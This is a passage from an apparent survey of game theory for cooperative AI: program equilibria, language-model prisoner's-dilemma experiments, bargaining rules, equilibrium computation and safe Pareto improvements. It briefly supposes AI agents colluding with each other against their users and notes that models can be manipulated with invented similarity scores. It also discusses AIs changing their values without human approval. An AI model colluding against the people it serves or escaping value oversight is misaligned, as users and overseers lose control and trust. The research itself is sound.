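In the simplest example, each developer picks a threshold, and their agent cooperates if the reported difference between the agents is no greater than that threshold. The reported difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If both thresholds are 1, the agents always cooperate. If one developer lowers theirs to 0.75 to defect more often, the gap grows to 0.25, so this developer's agent cooperates half the time and the other agent three quarters of the time. In the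 standard dilemma, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. The developer therefore gains 0.5 by cooperating less and loses 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 because the other agent also cooperates less. The change breaks even, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. If cooperating raised the other player's payoff by 3 instead, the change would leave the developer worse off.

Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a folk theorem for two players, which says that any pair of individually rational strategies in the stage game is an equilibrium under some measure of difference. The proof uses a measure that equals 0 if both developers submitted the expected policies and 1 if either did not, and each policy punishes when the measure is 1. Such a measure can support very unequal outcomes. For example, one agent in the standard Prisoner's Dilemma can always cooperate while the other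 defects a third of the time, which gives them payoffs of about 1.33 and 2.33, respectively.

That measure has little to do with similarity in the ordinary sense, since under it two unlike policies can count as matching and two copies can count as different. More natural measures allow a narrower range of outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues consider symmetric games in which payoffs are sums of separate contributions, and measures that treat both players alike and never rate another policy as closer than an exact copy. They also assume that a policy can look as different as possible from its opponent whichever way it plays. Under these conditions, an equilibrium gives both players the same payoff unless another equilibrium is better for both. The reason is that a developer who was getting less could submit a copy of the other's policy.

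Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether learning agents could find such equilibria by training neural networks on a more complicated dilemma, in which full cooperation gives each player a payoff of −1 and full defection gives −5. They trained two networks in turn, each to do as well as possible against the other. All 26 runs that started from random networks ended at or close to mutual defection. In another 28 runs, they first trained each network to do well against copies of itself and against random opponents. The networks then reached a partly cooperative equilibrium in 26 of these runs, and the average payoff over all 28 was about −2.77. However, they had cooperated almost fully at the end of the first stage and became less cooperative when trained against each other.

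### Language models with similarity scores

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, told nine language models that the other player's decision-making was a certain percentage similar to theirs, then had them play the standard prisoner's dilemma once. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, all the models except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time.

Six models, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, always defected at a score of 0, reached full cooperation between 60 and 80 per cent, and always cooperated at 100 per cent. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at a score of 80 per cent, where it did so 70 per cent of the time, but it never cooperated at the highest scores. GPT-4o mixed cooperation and defection throughout.

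The models' written reasoning suggests that they interpreted the score differently. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other player's choice as something it could not influence, which fits *causal decision theory*, where only the effects of an action count. Other models treated the score as the chance that the other player would make the same choice. This fits *evidential decision theory*, where what an action reveals also counts. In this experiment the score was fixed before the models chose, so defecting could not lower it. The dispute does not arise in the work of Oesterheld and colleagues, where a developer who submits a less cooperative policy changes the number that the other agent sees.

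Kundu and colleagues turned the second way of reasoning into an equilibrium concept. A player considering a switch to another action assumes that the other player will also switch with probability b, and will otherwise keep its current action. If both are cooperating in the standard dilemma, a player who switches to defection expects 1 × b + 3 × (1 − b), or 3 − 2b. That is no better than the 2 it gets from mutual cooperation if b is at least 1/2. At b = 0 the concept is the same as Nash equilibrium, and at b = 1 the players choose whatever is best for both if they act alike.

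The concept also predicts that the required b falls from 50 to 20 per cent if cooperation gives the other player 3 units more than in the standard dilemma. When Kundu and colleagues raised the benefit by 3 units in one test and 7 in another, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma reached almost full cooperation at scores between 10 and 30 per cent. Cooperation was much harder to achieve in a game with more than two players.

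A score justifies cooperation only if it carries information about what the other player will do. When the prompt said that the score came from comparing die rolls or coin tosses, only two of the five models tested, DeepSeek and Gemma, treated it as uninformative. Even they sometimes cooperated when the meaningless score reached 100 per cent. Three models in the main experiment cooperated after learning only that a score existed but was unavailable. Someone could therefore exploit such models by inventing a score.

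Kundu and colleagues also computed real scores in two ways, either by measuring how often two models gave the same answers on a test or by asking a model to judge its similarity to another from the other's answers and explanations. They then let the models play with these scores:

| Source of the score | Average payoff with measured agreement | Average payoff with the models' own judgements |
|---|---|---|
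| Moral dilemmas | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Personality test | 1.71 | 1.63 |
| Decision theory problems | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions | 1.02 | 1.62 |

The models' answers to the hard academic questions differed so much that the models almost always defected when they saw the measured similarity scores. But after reading each other's explanations, they judged themselves to be very similar and often cooperated. Whether that trust is justified depends on the partner. A model that cooperates with GPT 5.4 mini because of a high similarity score gets 0, while mutual defection would give 1 and mutual cooperation 2.

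The experiment used relatively cheap models at low reasoning effort, so the strongest models may respond differently. Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding, from tests of Claude Opus 4.7, that more capable models tend to favour evidential decision theory more. If that trend continues, similarity could become a stronger reason for AI agents to cooperate with each other, including against their users.

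Similarity between agents may affect cooperation even when they aren't given a score for it. In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, Potter and colleagues studied 276 pairs of language models in eight games. Pairs with more similar internal representations cooperated more but produced less novel and creative results.

### Agents that treat their own choices as evidence

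Agents might also work out for themselves how similar they are. *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* (Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents built on foundation models settled into stable cooperation in simple social dilemmas when they planned optimally. According to Kundu and colleagues, these agents inferred their similarity from their past interactions.

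Meulemans and colleagues explain this with a model of an *embedded* agent, which predicts its own future actions along with everything else and is uncertain about how it makes decisions. If such an agent has concluded that its partner behaves as it does, its own inclination to cooperate is evidence that the partner will cooperate too. They propose an *embedded equilibrium* to replace Nash equilibrium for such agents.

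*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes an earlier version of the concept, with the example of two agents that play the dilemma once and both expect their choices to match. Both cooperate, and nothing they see contradicts their expectation. But *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) notes that in this version, the agents' beliefs about actions they never take don't have to be accurate. The partner might have cooperated anyway, in which case defecting would have earned 3. Because the agents never find out, they remain in this kind of equilibrium even though it is not a Nash equilibrium. Agents in this framework that treat their own choices as independent of everyone else's still behave approximately as in a Nash equilibrium, so the cooperation comes from the agents' beliefs about how their own choices relate to others'.

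### Private information

Agents may fail to reach a good outcome because each knows something the other doesn't. Suppose a seller can make a part at a cost of 2 or 6, with equal probability, and only the seller knows which. The part is worth 8 to the buyer. If the buyer makes a single offer, its best offer is 2, which the seller accepts only when the cost is low. The buyer averages 3, the seller gets nothing, and half the time they miss a trade worth 2. The seller could reveal the cost, but then the buyer would offer exactly that amount.

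Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton studied programs that can reveal private information only when certain conditions are met. Here, the seller's program could reveal the cost only to a buyer's program that will pay 0.5 above it. The two then always trade, and the buyer gets 3.5 on average while the seller gets 0.5.

DiGiovanni and Clifton proved a folk theorem for such programs in 2023. In Cooper and colleagues' description of the construction, a shared random device first determines whether the programs follow the agreement immediately or simulate all the others. After a simulation, each program follows the agreement if the others did and otherwise punishes the one that deviated. The device makes all the programs stop simulating at the same depth, so the simulations don't multiply.

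The theorem requires that players can prove what they reveal. If sellers could lie, one with a cost of 2 would claim a cost of 6 and collect 6.5. The theorem also assumes that programs can see the probabilities with which the others randomise, which a simulation would not normally show. As in other program games, developers who prepare for different agreements may submit programs that punish each other.

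### Agents that cannot interact at all

Some philosophers and AI researchers have asked whether agents could cooperate when they are too far apart in the universe for any signal ever to pass between them. Such agents can't read, simulate or punish one another, but if they reason alike, each might take its own choice as evidence about the others' choices. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, analyses this idea using *dependency equilibria*, which the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn introduced.

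A dependency equilibrium is a shared belief about what all the players will do together. Each action with positive probability under this belief must have the highest expected payoff for the player who takes it, given what taking it implies about the others. In the standard dilemma, suppose both players believe that they will both cooperate with probability 0.99 and both defect with probability 0.01. A player who cooperates then expects 2, and one who defects expects 1. Cooperation remains better as the probability of defection shrinks to zero, so certain mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium in the limit.

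Spohn showed that, in two-player games, any outcome at least as good for both players as some Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium. Treutlein extended the result to more players and to players who are unsure of one another's values. In the proof, each player believes that if it departs from the agreed action, the others will turn out to be playing the Nash equilibrium. This belief deters departures, as the threat of punishment does in grim trigger.

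Treutlein's theorem goes further, because the feared response can be any set of strategies against which no player could do better than under the agreement, even if it isn't an equilibrium. Rowena and Colin's even split qualifies if Rowena believes that whenever she is greedy, Colin is punishing. An outcome in which one player exploits the other in the dilemma with the option to harm also qualifies, if each believes that whenever they depart from the plan, the other is choosing harm. Dependency equilibria therefore allow many of the same bad outcomes as repetition.

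In a repeated game, a player has reason to expect punishment because the others can see what it did. Here the expectation has to come from similarity alone. My copy plausibly defects when I defect, but it is much harder to see why Rowena's greed should be evidence that Colin, whose position and options differ from hers, is punishing her. Treutlein also assumes that all players hold the same beliefs about one another's actions, and calls this too restrictive unless something produces those beliefs, such as mutual simulation or repeated interaction, which is unavailable to agents that can never interact.

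Whether compromise is the better choice also depends on the number of agents. In one of Treutlein's examples, each agent is equally likely to hold either of two sets of values. An agent can compromise, which produces 2 units of value by both standards, or act selfishly, which produces 3 by its own standard and none by the other. Suppose that either all the agents compromise or all of them act selfishly. With two agents, compromise gives each an expected 2 + 2 = 4, while selfishness gives 3 from its own action and an average of 1.5 from the other agent, or 4.5. With ten agents, compromise gives 20 and selfishness gives 3 + 9 × 1.5 = 16.5. Acting selfishly adds 1 unit from an agent's own action, but it is evidence that each other agent will produce an average of 0.5 units less for it, so compromise is better once there are more than three agents.

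## Finding and agreeing on one equilibrium among many

Repeated interaction can sustain many different outcomes, and so can programs that read each other's code. Agents that would all benefit from cooperating must therefore settle on the same way to cooperate. If they don't, the threats meant to protect an agreement can lock them into conflict.

### When two sound strategies collide

Suppose two developers build agents to play the standard dilemma at δ = 0.9. Both choose the unequal plan, with three rounds of mutual cooperation followed by one in which only one player defects, and both enforce it with grim trigger. But each developer expects its own agent to be the one that defects. The agents cooperate for three rounds, and then both defect. Each treats the other's defection as a violation of the plan and defects forever.

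Each agent averages about 1.27. If both had followed the same version of the plan, the favoured agent would have averaged 2.21 and the other 1.58, so both do worse than even the less favoured agent would have. Their strategies belong to different subgame perfect equilibria.

Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, warn that each player may pick an equilibrium that is slightly better for itself, and that the resulting combination of strategies may be neither an equilibrium nor a good outcome. Players who want to be fair can also choose incompatible strategies. *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* gives an example based on Chicken, a game in which each player wants the other to give way and both suffer if neither does. If they take turns giving way, one player averages 1.75 and the other 0.5. For equal payoffs, one would have to give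 way twelve times for every seven times the other does. If one team trains its agents to take turns and another trains its agents to equalise payoffs, the agents could end up punishing each other.

### How much trust cooperation needs

One way to compare equilibria is to ask how risky each is for a player who doesn't know what the other will do. Suppose a player in the standard dilemma is choosing between grim trigger and always defecting, and expects the other player to use one of the same two strategies. The player's average payoffs are:

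| | Other uses grim trigger | Other always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Use grim trigger** | 2 | δ |
| **Always defect** | 3 − 2δ | 1 |

A player who uses grim trigger against a constant defector gets 0 once and 1 from then on, which averages δ. A player who always defects against grim trigger gets 3 once and then 1, which averages 3 − 2δ. If the other player is equally likely to use either strategy, grim trigger is at least as good when

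$$\frac{2+\delta}{2}\;\ge\;\frac{(3-2\delta)+1}{2}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \delta\;\ge\;\frac{2}{3}$$

Cooperation is an equilibrium once δ reaches 1/2, but between 1/2 and 2/3 it is riskier than always defecting. Above 2/3, grim trigger *risk-dominates* always defecting, in John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's terminology.

More generally, grim trigger is worthwhile if the player thinks the other will use it with probability at least (1 − δ)/δ. At δ = 1/2, the player has to be certain that the other will use it. At δ = 0.6 the required probability is 67 per cent, and at δ = 0.9 it is only 11 per cent. Patience therefore both makes cooperation possible and reduces the trust it requires.

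*Prisoners' Other Dilemma* argues that the risk-dominance threshold is a better measure of how likely cooperation is than the lowest δ at which cooperation is an equilibrium. The two can differ widely because only the risk-dominance threshold depends on what a cooperator gets when the other player defects. If that payoff fell from 0 to −3 in the standard dilemma, grim trigger would still be an equilibrium from δ = 1/2 but would risk-dominate constant defection only from δ = 5/6. Laboratory experiments, which Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) survey in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, can test such predictions.

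Other selection criteria lead to different results. According to *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Oscar Volij showed that if players use strategies with a limited number of internal states, constant defection is the only *stochastically stable* strategy, which roughly means that a population keeps returning to it despite rare random changes. Other evolutionary criteria allow very different sets of payoffs, depending on how the theorist defines stability and penalizes complex strategies.

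Risk dominance also doesn't help the two agents with conflicting plans choose one, because the plans are mirror images and therefore equally risky.

### Would players carry out a punishment that hurts both?

Another way to narrow the choice is to check whether the players would still want to carry out a punishment after a defection. Under grim trigger, both would then get 1 per round, although they could get 2 each by agreeing to forgive and start again. If they would always agree to this, a player could defect, collect 3 and return to cooperation, so the threat would deter nobody. Subgame perfection doesn't rule this out, because it requires only that no player would gain by abandoning the punishment alone. An agreement is *renegotiation-proof* if the players would never all prefer to replace the rest of it.

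Cooperation in the standard dilemma can pass this test with a different punishment. After a betrayal, the betrayer cooperates for one round while the victim defects, and then both return to cooperation. The victim gets 3 in the punishment round, so it has no reason to forgive early. The betrayer gains 1 by defecting and then gets 0 instead of 2, so betrayal is unprofitable if δ is at least 1/2. Refusing the punishment also gains 1 now and leads to another round of it, so the same condition applies. Renegotiation-proof cooperation is therefore possible at the same δ as cooperation under grim trigger.

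Rowena and Colin have no such option. Rowena averages below 10 only if Colin punishes her in some rounds, which also leaves him with less than 10. Both would then prefer to return to the even split. If they always renegotiated to an efficient outcome, Colin would never punish her. Punishment is his only threat, so Rowena would then take 100 in every round and leave him with 1.

An owner who cannot replace their program cannot renegotiate, but they also lose a way to recover if the other side has merely chosen a different equilibrium.

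### Bargaining over the division

Bargaining theories provide general rules for choosing one outcome. Three common rules measure each player's gain from the *disagreement point*, the payoffs the players would get without an agreement. The Nash solution maximises the product of the players' gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each player the same fraction of their maximum possible gain. The egalitarian solution maximises the smaller of the two gains.

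Suppose Rowena and Colin use their minmax payoffs, 0 and 1, as the disagreement point. Every efficient outcome is a mixture of even and greedy splits that Colin accepts, and along these mixtures Colin loses 1 for every 10 that Rowena gains. The three rules choose these averages:

| Rule | Rowena | Colin |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 50 | 6 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 52.6 | 5.7 |
| Egalitarian | 10 | 10 |

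Under the Nash outcome, Rowena would split greedily in four rounds out of nine. If the disagreement point is instead the equilibrium of a single round, where Rowena gets 100 and Colin 1, all three rules give the greedy split because no other outcome gives Rowena as much.

The egalitarian rule also depends on the units used to measure payoffs. Critch notes that the usual axioms of utility theory do not fix the zero point or the scale of anyone's payoffs. If a theorist divided all of Rowena's payoffs by ten, the egalitarian outcome would change to match the Nash solution, although nothing about the players had changed. The outcomes under the other two rules would stay the same.

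Players can sometimes coordinate without any rule by choosing an outcome that stands out, which Thomas Schelling called a *focal point*. In the standard dilemma, steady mutual cooperation is an obvious candidate because it is simple, equal and efficient. The two agents with conflicting plans could have coordinated on it. For Rowena and Colin, however, the even split and an equal number of even and greedy rounds might both seem natural. What stands out also depends on shared background, which AI systems from different developers may lack.

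### Boundaries as a starting point

Critch proposes that existing boundaries should determine the disagreement point. A boundary is whatever separates an agent from its surroundings, such as a cell membrane, a fence or a firewall. Before negotiating, one would ask whether a physical barrier already protects each side well enough that it can withdraw. If not, a social convention might. If there is no such convention, one could ask whether the agents, before they knew who would benefit, would have agreed to respect each other's boundaries. Each agent's fallback would then be what it could achieve within its own boundary.

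This gives bargaining a starting point that depends less on who can make the worst threat, but the choice of boundary can decide the outcome. If a boundary protects Rowena from Colin's punishment, she can secure 100, and Colin has nothing to bargain with. If it protects Colin's right to refuse a split, her fallback is 0. Someone has to decide which boundary is legitimate, and the two players want opposite answers. Critch acknowledges that wars are largely about crossing existing boundaries and drawing new ones.

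In a comment on the proposal, Vladimir Nesov suggested that bargaining could happen at several levels. If talks that respect one set of boundaries fail, the conflict would escalate to a tighter, less comfortable set, where the agents could bargain again.

Critch also mentions the "coco" solution, which needs no fixed disagreement point but assumes that players can compensate each other with something like money. John Wentworth, another commenter, thought this assumption reasonable when the amounts are small enough for value to be roughly proportional to money. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that it would not hold in the most important cases, such as superintelligent systems dividing the resources of the universe.

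### Calculating an equilibrium

Players who agree on a rule still have to work out what it implies. The folk theorem seems to give a method: calculate how to hold each player to their minmax payoff, choose an outcome that gives everyone more than that, and threaten to hold anyone who deviates to their minmax payoff.

This works well with two players because standard methods can quickly calculate the harshest punishment. *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Games* (Littman and Stone, 2005) uses this to find an equilibrium for players who care about their long-run average payoff. "Polynomial-time" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the game, which computer scientists treat as efficient. *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games* (Munoz de Cote and Littman, 2012) extends the method to games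 in which actions also change the situation the players face next. This second algorithm is designed to find the egalitarian outcome, so two players who both use it have also solved the problem of which equilibrium to choose. *An Approximate Subgame-Perfect Equilibrium Computation Technique for Repeated Games* (2010) gives an approximate method for players who discount the future.

With three or more players, the recipe can fail at the first step. Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2007), in *The Myth of the Folk Theorem*, show this with a game built from a network of n points. Two punishers each name a point and one of three colours, and the third player tries to guess a point that one of them named. The third player gets 1 if the guess is correct or if the punishers contradict each other, either by giving one point two colours or two linked points the same colour, and 0 otherwise.

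If the network can be coloured so that no two linked points share a colour, the punishers can use that colouring to hold the third player to 1/n. Otherwise, the third player can get at least 1/n + 1/(3n²). Anyone who could calculate minmax payoffs accurately could therefore tell whether such a colouring exists, a problem for which nobody knows an efficient general method.

Players might avoid this difficulty by using milder punishments, so Borgs and colleagues also prove a more general result. They start with any game that two players play once and add a third player, called the kibitzer. In each round, the kibitzer picks one of the other players and suggests a different action. That player pays the kibitzer the extra amount the suggested action would have earned, or receives the difference from the kibitzer if it would have earned less.

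Each of the original players can avoid a loss by choosing a best reply to the other. The kibitzer can avoid a loss by suggesting actions to a player with the same probabilities that player already uses. Since every payment goes from one participant to another, all three must have an average payoff of 0 in equilibrium. If the original players ever failed to play an equilibrium of their own game, the kibitzer could suggest a better action and make a profit. So in every equilibrium of the repeated three-player game, they must play an equilibrium of the two-player game in each round. The same construction works for any number of players, so finding an equilibrium of a repeated game is in general as hard as finding one for a single-round game with one fewer player. Computer scientists know of no efficient method for that problem, even with two players, and doubt that one exists.

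No outcome of the kibitzer's game gives all three players more than their minmax payoffs, so one could object that the usual folk theorem doesn't apply. Borgs and colleagues reply that the players could also have an option to harm the others slightly without reducing their own payoffs. This would lower the minmax payoffs enough for the theorem to apply, but finding an equilibrium would still be just as hard.

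The result also limits what learning can achieve. If an efficient learning method were always a best reply when everyone else used it too, running it would be an efficient way to find an equilibrium. So if there is no efficient way to find an equilibrium, no such learning method exists for games with three or more players.

### Ways around the difficulty

Hardness results concern the worst cases, and many games are easier. Andersen and Conitzer (2013), in *Fast Equilibrium Computation for Infinitely Repeated Games*, point out that a punishment only has to be harsh enough to make deviating unprofitable. Their method picks a few actions at random for each punisher, lets the punishers randomise over them, and calculates the deviator's best reply. It then searches for an outcome that gives everyone at least as much as they would get if punished.

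In a large two-player game with payoffs drawn at random between 0 and 1, such a punishment usually holds a player to little more than 1/2, and about a quarter of all outcomes give both players more than 1/2. The search therefore tends to succeed quickly, and it often works with three players too. It generally fails when one player's gain is always another's loss. The search returns the first suitable outcome it finds, so two agents that run it separately may find different equilibria unless they use the same random numbers.

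Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, accept the proof by Borgs and colleagues but dispute its significance. If efficient computation matters because real players have limited computing power, then a player who considers deviating should face the same limits. Halpern and colleagues also let players remember secret information from earlier rounds. Under these assumptions, the players can use encryption to coordinate a punishment:

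1. The players repeat an agreed sequence of actions.
2. If someone deviates, the others use their moves to send messages, with some actions standing for 0 and the rest for 1. Each publishes an encryption key, and one of them sends the others an encrypted random number.
3. The punishers use this shared secret to generate moves that look random to the deviator but that they can coordinate.

Secret coordination makes the punishment harsher and also easy to calculate, because the punishers no longer have to randomise independently. A computer can then find an approximate equilibrium efficiently, if secure public-key encryption exists.

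In this version, players may lose more by punishing than they gain from it. Halpern and colleagues therefore also construct a version with credible threats, in which punishments end after a limited time. Players in that version have to replace their keys regularly, because a strategy that happened to contain the right secret key could otherwise exploit it for a long time.

These strategies work only if the players have already agreed on the sequence of actions, the code and the order in which they send messages. A group can use an efficient algorithm to work out how to sustain an agreement, but separate players still need a reason to run the same algorithm.

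### AI systems with different principals

The people or organisations that an AI system acts for are its *principals*. *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* treats each principal's choice of system to deploy as a move in a game between principals. Ideally, the systems they deploy would together produce a good outcome by some standard they all accept, and no principal would gain by deploying a different one. But many combinations can meet both conditions, so the principals have to agree on one.

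They may also have to agree on how their systems form beliefs. Suppose one system threatens another, which would lose 20 by giving in and 100 if the threat were carried out. The target should give in if it thinks the chance that the threat is real is more than 20 per cent. The threatener believes the target puts this chance at 50 per cent, so it commits itself to the threat. But the target puts it at 10 per cent and refuses, so the threatener carries out the threat and both are worse off. If both knew the target's estimate, this would not happen, because the target would give in at 50 per cent and the threatener would have no reason to make the threat at 10 per cent. The post calls the choice of shared starting beliefs the *prior selection problem*.

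The principals could solve both problems by building a single system together, or by agreeing in detail on what each will deploy. More modestly, they could agree only on procedures for the most dangerous disputes, including a standard for judging which beliefs best fit the evidence that both sides can see. Averaging the systems' reported beliefs would not work, because a threatened system would have reason to understate how seriously it took the threat.

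A commenter objected that these problems arise only if the systems don't know whom they are dealing with, since principals who can coordinate could make their systems compatible. Another reader replied that a system can know a lot about its partner and still fail to coordinate, because there may be far more situations than the principals can discuss in advance.

Being able to read each other's code doesn't guarantee success either. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, describe two AI assistants that have to agree on one of three meeting times. The principals get nothing unless both assistants choose the same time:

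| Time both choose | First principal | Second principal |
|---|---|---|
| Slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Slot 3 | 1 | 1 |

Each principal expects the other to submit a program that insists on its principal's favourite time but gives way to a program that never yields. The best reply is a program that never yields, so both principals submit one and the meeting doesn't take place.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, gives a similar example with commitments. Two AIs each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of a resource, before either can check what the other has done. Each could promise to withdraw its demand if the two demands turned out to be incompatible. But an AI that makes this promise invites the other to demand more, so both may prefer an unconditional commitment.

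### Making conflict less costly

A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off as before, whatever strategies they started with. Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced the idea in 2022. The agents make the same demands as before but replace the worst consequences of failed bargaining with less harmful ones, so they don't have to agree on what is fair.

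For example, two countries that would otherwise fight over a territory could hold a lottery in which each side's chance of winning equals its chance of winning the war. An AI could also adopt a *surrogate goal* by coming to dislike some harmless event slightly more than a real loss. Someone trying to extort concessions from it would then threaten to cause that event, and carrying out the threat would do no real damage.

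DiGiovanni and colleagues build such improvements into programs. A *renegotiation program* first computes what would happen if both sides followed their original programs. If the result is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they adopt it. In the meeting example, both could propose slot 3 whenever their first choices clash, which would give each principal 1 instead of 0.

An agent that expects others to exploit it may not want to adopt an improvement, even one that would benefit everyone once adopted. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that if players don't expect others to punish them for renegotiating, each weakly prefers a renegotiation program. Under similar assumptions, each can also secure the lowest payoff it would get in any efficient outcome. In the meeting example, this is 1 for each principal, the same as each would get by giving in completely. The players don't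 need to agree on a single improvement in advance to secure this payoff, because each program can propose a set of acceptable ones.

DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that renegotiation cannot guarantee more than this. A principal who expects the other to give way may hold out for 3 and refuse any compromise. If both do this, each gets 1.

In the standard dilemma, the guarantee doesn't help. Among the efficient outcomes that repetition can sustain, each player's worst gives them an average payoff close to the 1 they would get from permanent mutual defection. The two agents with conflicting plans would recover only if both happened to propose the same way back to cooperation.

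The Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda lists several assumptions that still need work. The proofs assume that agents commit at the same time, although in practice one might announce its commitment first to influence the other. They also assume that each agent can check exactly how the other would have behaved in different circumstances. According to the agenda, one of the published programs also needs repair because it offers a fallback unconditionally, so the other side has little to lose by bargaining harder.

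Another problem is that agents may demand more if they know that failure will be less harmful, much as insurance can encourage people to take risks. One could require that an agent's demands not depend on whether the other side takes part in the improvement. But an agent could meet this requirement by always demanding 60 per cent, even if it would have demanded only 50 per cent had it known from the start that the other side would refuse to take part. Whether the requirement should also rule this out is an open question. Oesterheld has separately objected that even if an improvement is better for everyone than a particular default, agents might have reason to choose a third strategy over both.

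The Center expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements in most cases, but worries that earlier decisions could make them impossible. For example, as a sensible precaution against misalignment, developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal. The Center suggests letting an AI adopt a surrogate goal without approval when it cannot consult any human. It also plans to test whether current models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives. So far, its researchers have found the models mostly poor at reasoning about these ideas, even with substantial background material.

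## What people, learning algorithms and language models do in repeated games

Repeated games have many equilibria, so researchers use experiments to find out which ones players reach. Most of these experiments use the prisoner's dilemma. In the laboratory, the probability of another round serves as the discount factor δ. Participants usually play many repeated games with changing partners, so they have time to learn.

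### People

Dal Bó and Fréchette found in their surveys of these experiments that people often fail to cooperate even when cooperation is an equilibrium. Whether cooperation is risk dominant predicts their behaviour better. In the standard dilemma, cooperation becomes an equilibrium at δ = 1/2 but risk dominant only at δ = 2/3, so changes in δ should matter most around 2/3.

In *Algorithmic Cooperation* (2024), Kasberger, Martin and colleagues combined earlier laboratory data with new experiments. In their version of the dilemma, mutual defection pays 25, betraying a cooperator pays 50 and being betrayed pays 12. Mutual cooperation pays 32, 40 or 48. In the table below, "trust needed" is the lowest probability of meeting a grim-trigger player at which grim trigger does at least as well as constant defection. The last column gives the approximate share of choices that were cooperative.

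| δ | Reward | Is cooperation an equilibrium? | Is it risk-dominant? | Trust needed | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 | No | No | – | 8% |
| 0.75 | 32 | Yes | No | 81% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 40 | Yes | No | 72% | 21% |
| 0.9 | 32 | Yes | Yes | 22% | 36% |
| 0.5 | 48 | Yes | Yes | 38% | 45% |
| 0.75 | 40 | Yes | Yes | 27% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 40 | Yes | Yes | 9% | 80% |

When cooperation was an equilibrium but not risk-dominant, people cooperated only about a fifth of the time. They cooperated more in every case where it was risk-dominant, but the amount of trust cooperation requires doesn't fully explain how often they cooperated. People cooperated less with a reward of 32 and δ = 0.9 than with a reward of 48 and δ = 0.5, even though cooperation takes less trust in the first case, so the size of the reward seems to matter in itself.

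The new experiments had 240 participants in Düsseldorf and Potsdam and used high values of δ, 0.9 and 0.95. To estimate which strategies people used, Kasberger and colleagues assumed that each person followed one of 25 candidate strategies with occasional mistakes, and calculated which mixture best explained the choices. Variants of tit for tat and grim trigger accounted for 83 to 95 per cent of the mixture, and unconditional cooperation for at most 8 per cent. Most people who cooperated were therefore prepared to punish, as the equilibria in the folk theorem require.

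### Algorithms that learn by trial and error

A simple learning algorithm tries different actions and repeats those that have earned high rewards. If it doesn't condition its actions on what happened in earlier rounds, it tends to settle on defection in the standard prisoner's dilemma, where defection dominates. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites examples of this from 1996 and 2018.

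Kasberger and colleagues studied *Q-learning*, a common method that can take earlier rounds into account. The algorithm keeps a table with an estimate, Q(s, a), of the long-run payoff from taking action a in situation s. Here the situation is what both players did in the last one, two or three rounds. After each round, the algorithm updates the estimate for the action it took:

$$Q(s,a)\;\leftarrow\;(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\,\big[u+\delta\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\big]$$

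Here u is the payoff the algorithm just received, s′ is the new situation and α sets how fast the algorithm learns. Suppose α is 0.15, δ is 0.9, the old estimate is 10, the payoff is 2 and the best estimate for the new situation is 12. The new estimate is 0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × (2 + 0.9 × 12) = 10.42. The algorithm usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes picks one at random to explore, and does so less often as training goes on.

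This method works well if the other player's strategy is fixed. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out that this justification fails when both players are learning, because each is adapting to a strategy that keeps changing. He adds that noisy learners of this kind tend to select the risk-dominant equilibrium, even if another would be better for everyone.

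The results of Kasberger and colleagues partly fit this. Pairs of Q-learners cooperated only when cooperation was an equilibrium, and they cooperated more when it was also risk-dominant. But even in the most favourable conditions, they cooperated in no more than 60 per cent of rounds. With a reward of 40 and δ = 0.75, they almost never cooperated, whereas people cooperated about 60 per cent of the time.

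The algorithms also cooperated differently from people. They hardly ever learned grim trigger. Some learned tit for tat or *win-stay, lose-shift*, which cooperates whenever both players made the same choice in the previous round. Others learned to cooperate only after both had defected. Two players using this last strategy alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. This pair of strategies is never an equilibrium, because either player could gain by defecting in a cooperative round, and both will defect in the next round anyway. So algorithms can cooperate half the time without any threat of punishment for defecting.

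Cooperation also depended on how the researchers configured the algorithms. With a reward of 40, δ = 0.9 and a memory of one round, cooperation fell from about 40 to about 20 per cent when the algorithms were allowed to explore much more. At δ = 0.95, the same change made them cooperate slightly more than people. Two companies that deployed Q-learners in the same market could therefore see very different outcomes because of technical choices unrelated to the game.

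### Algorithms that set prices

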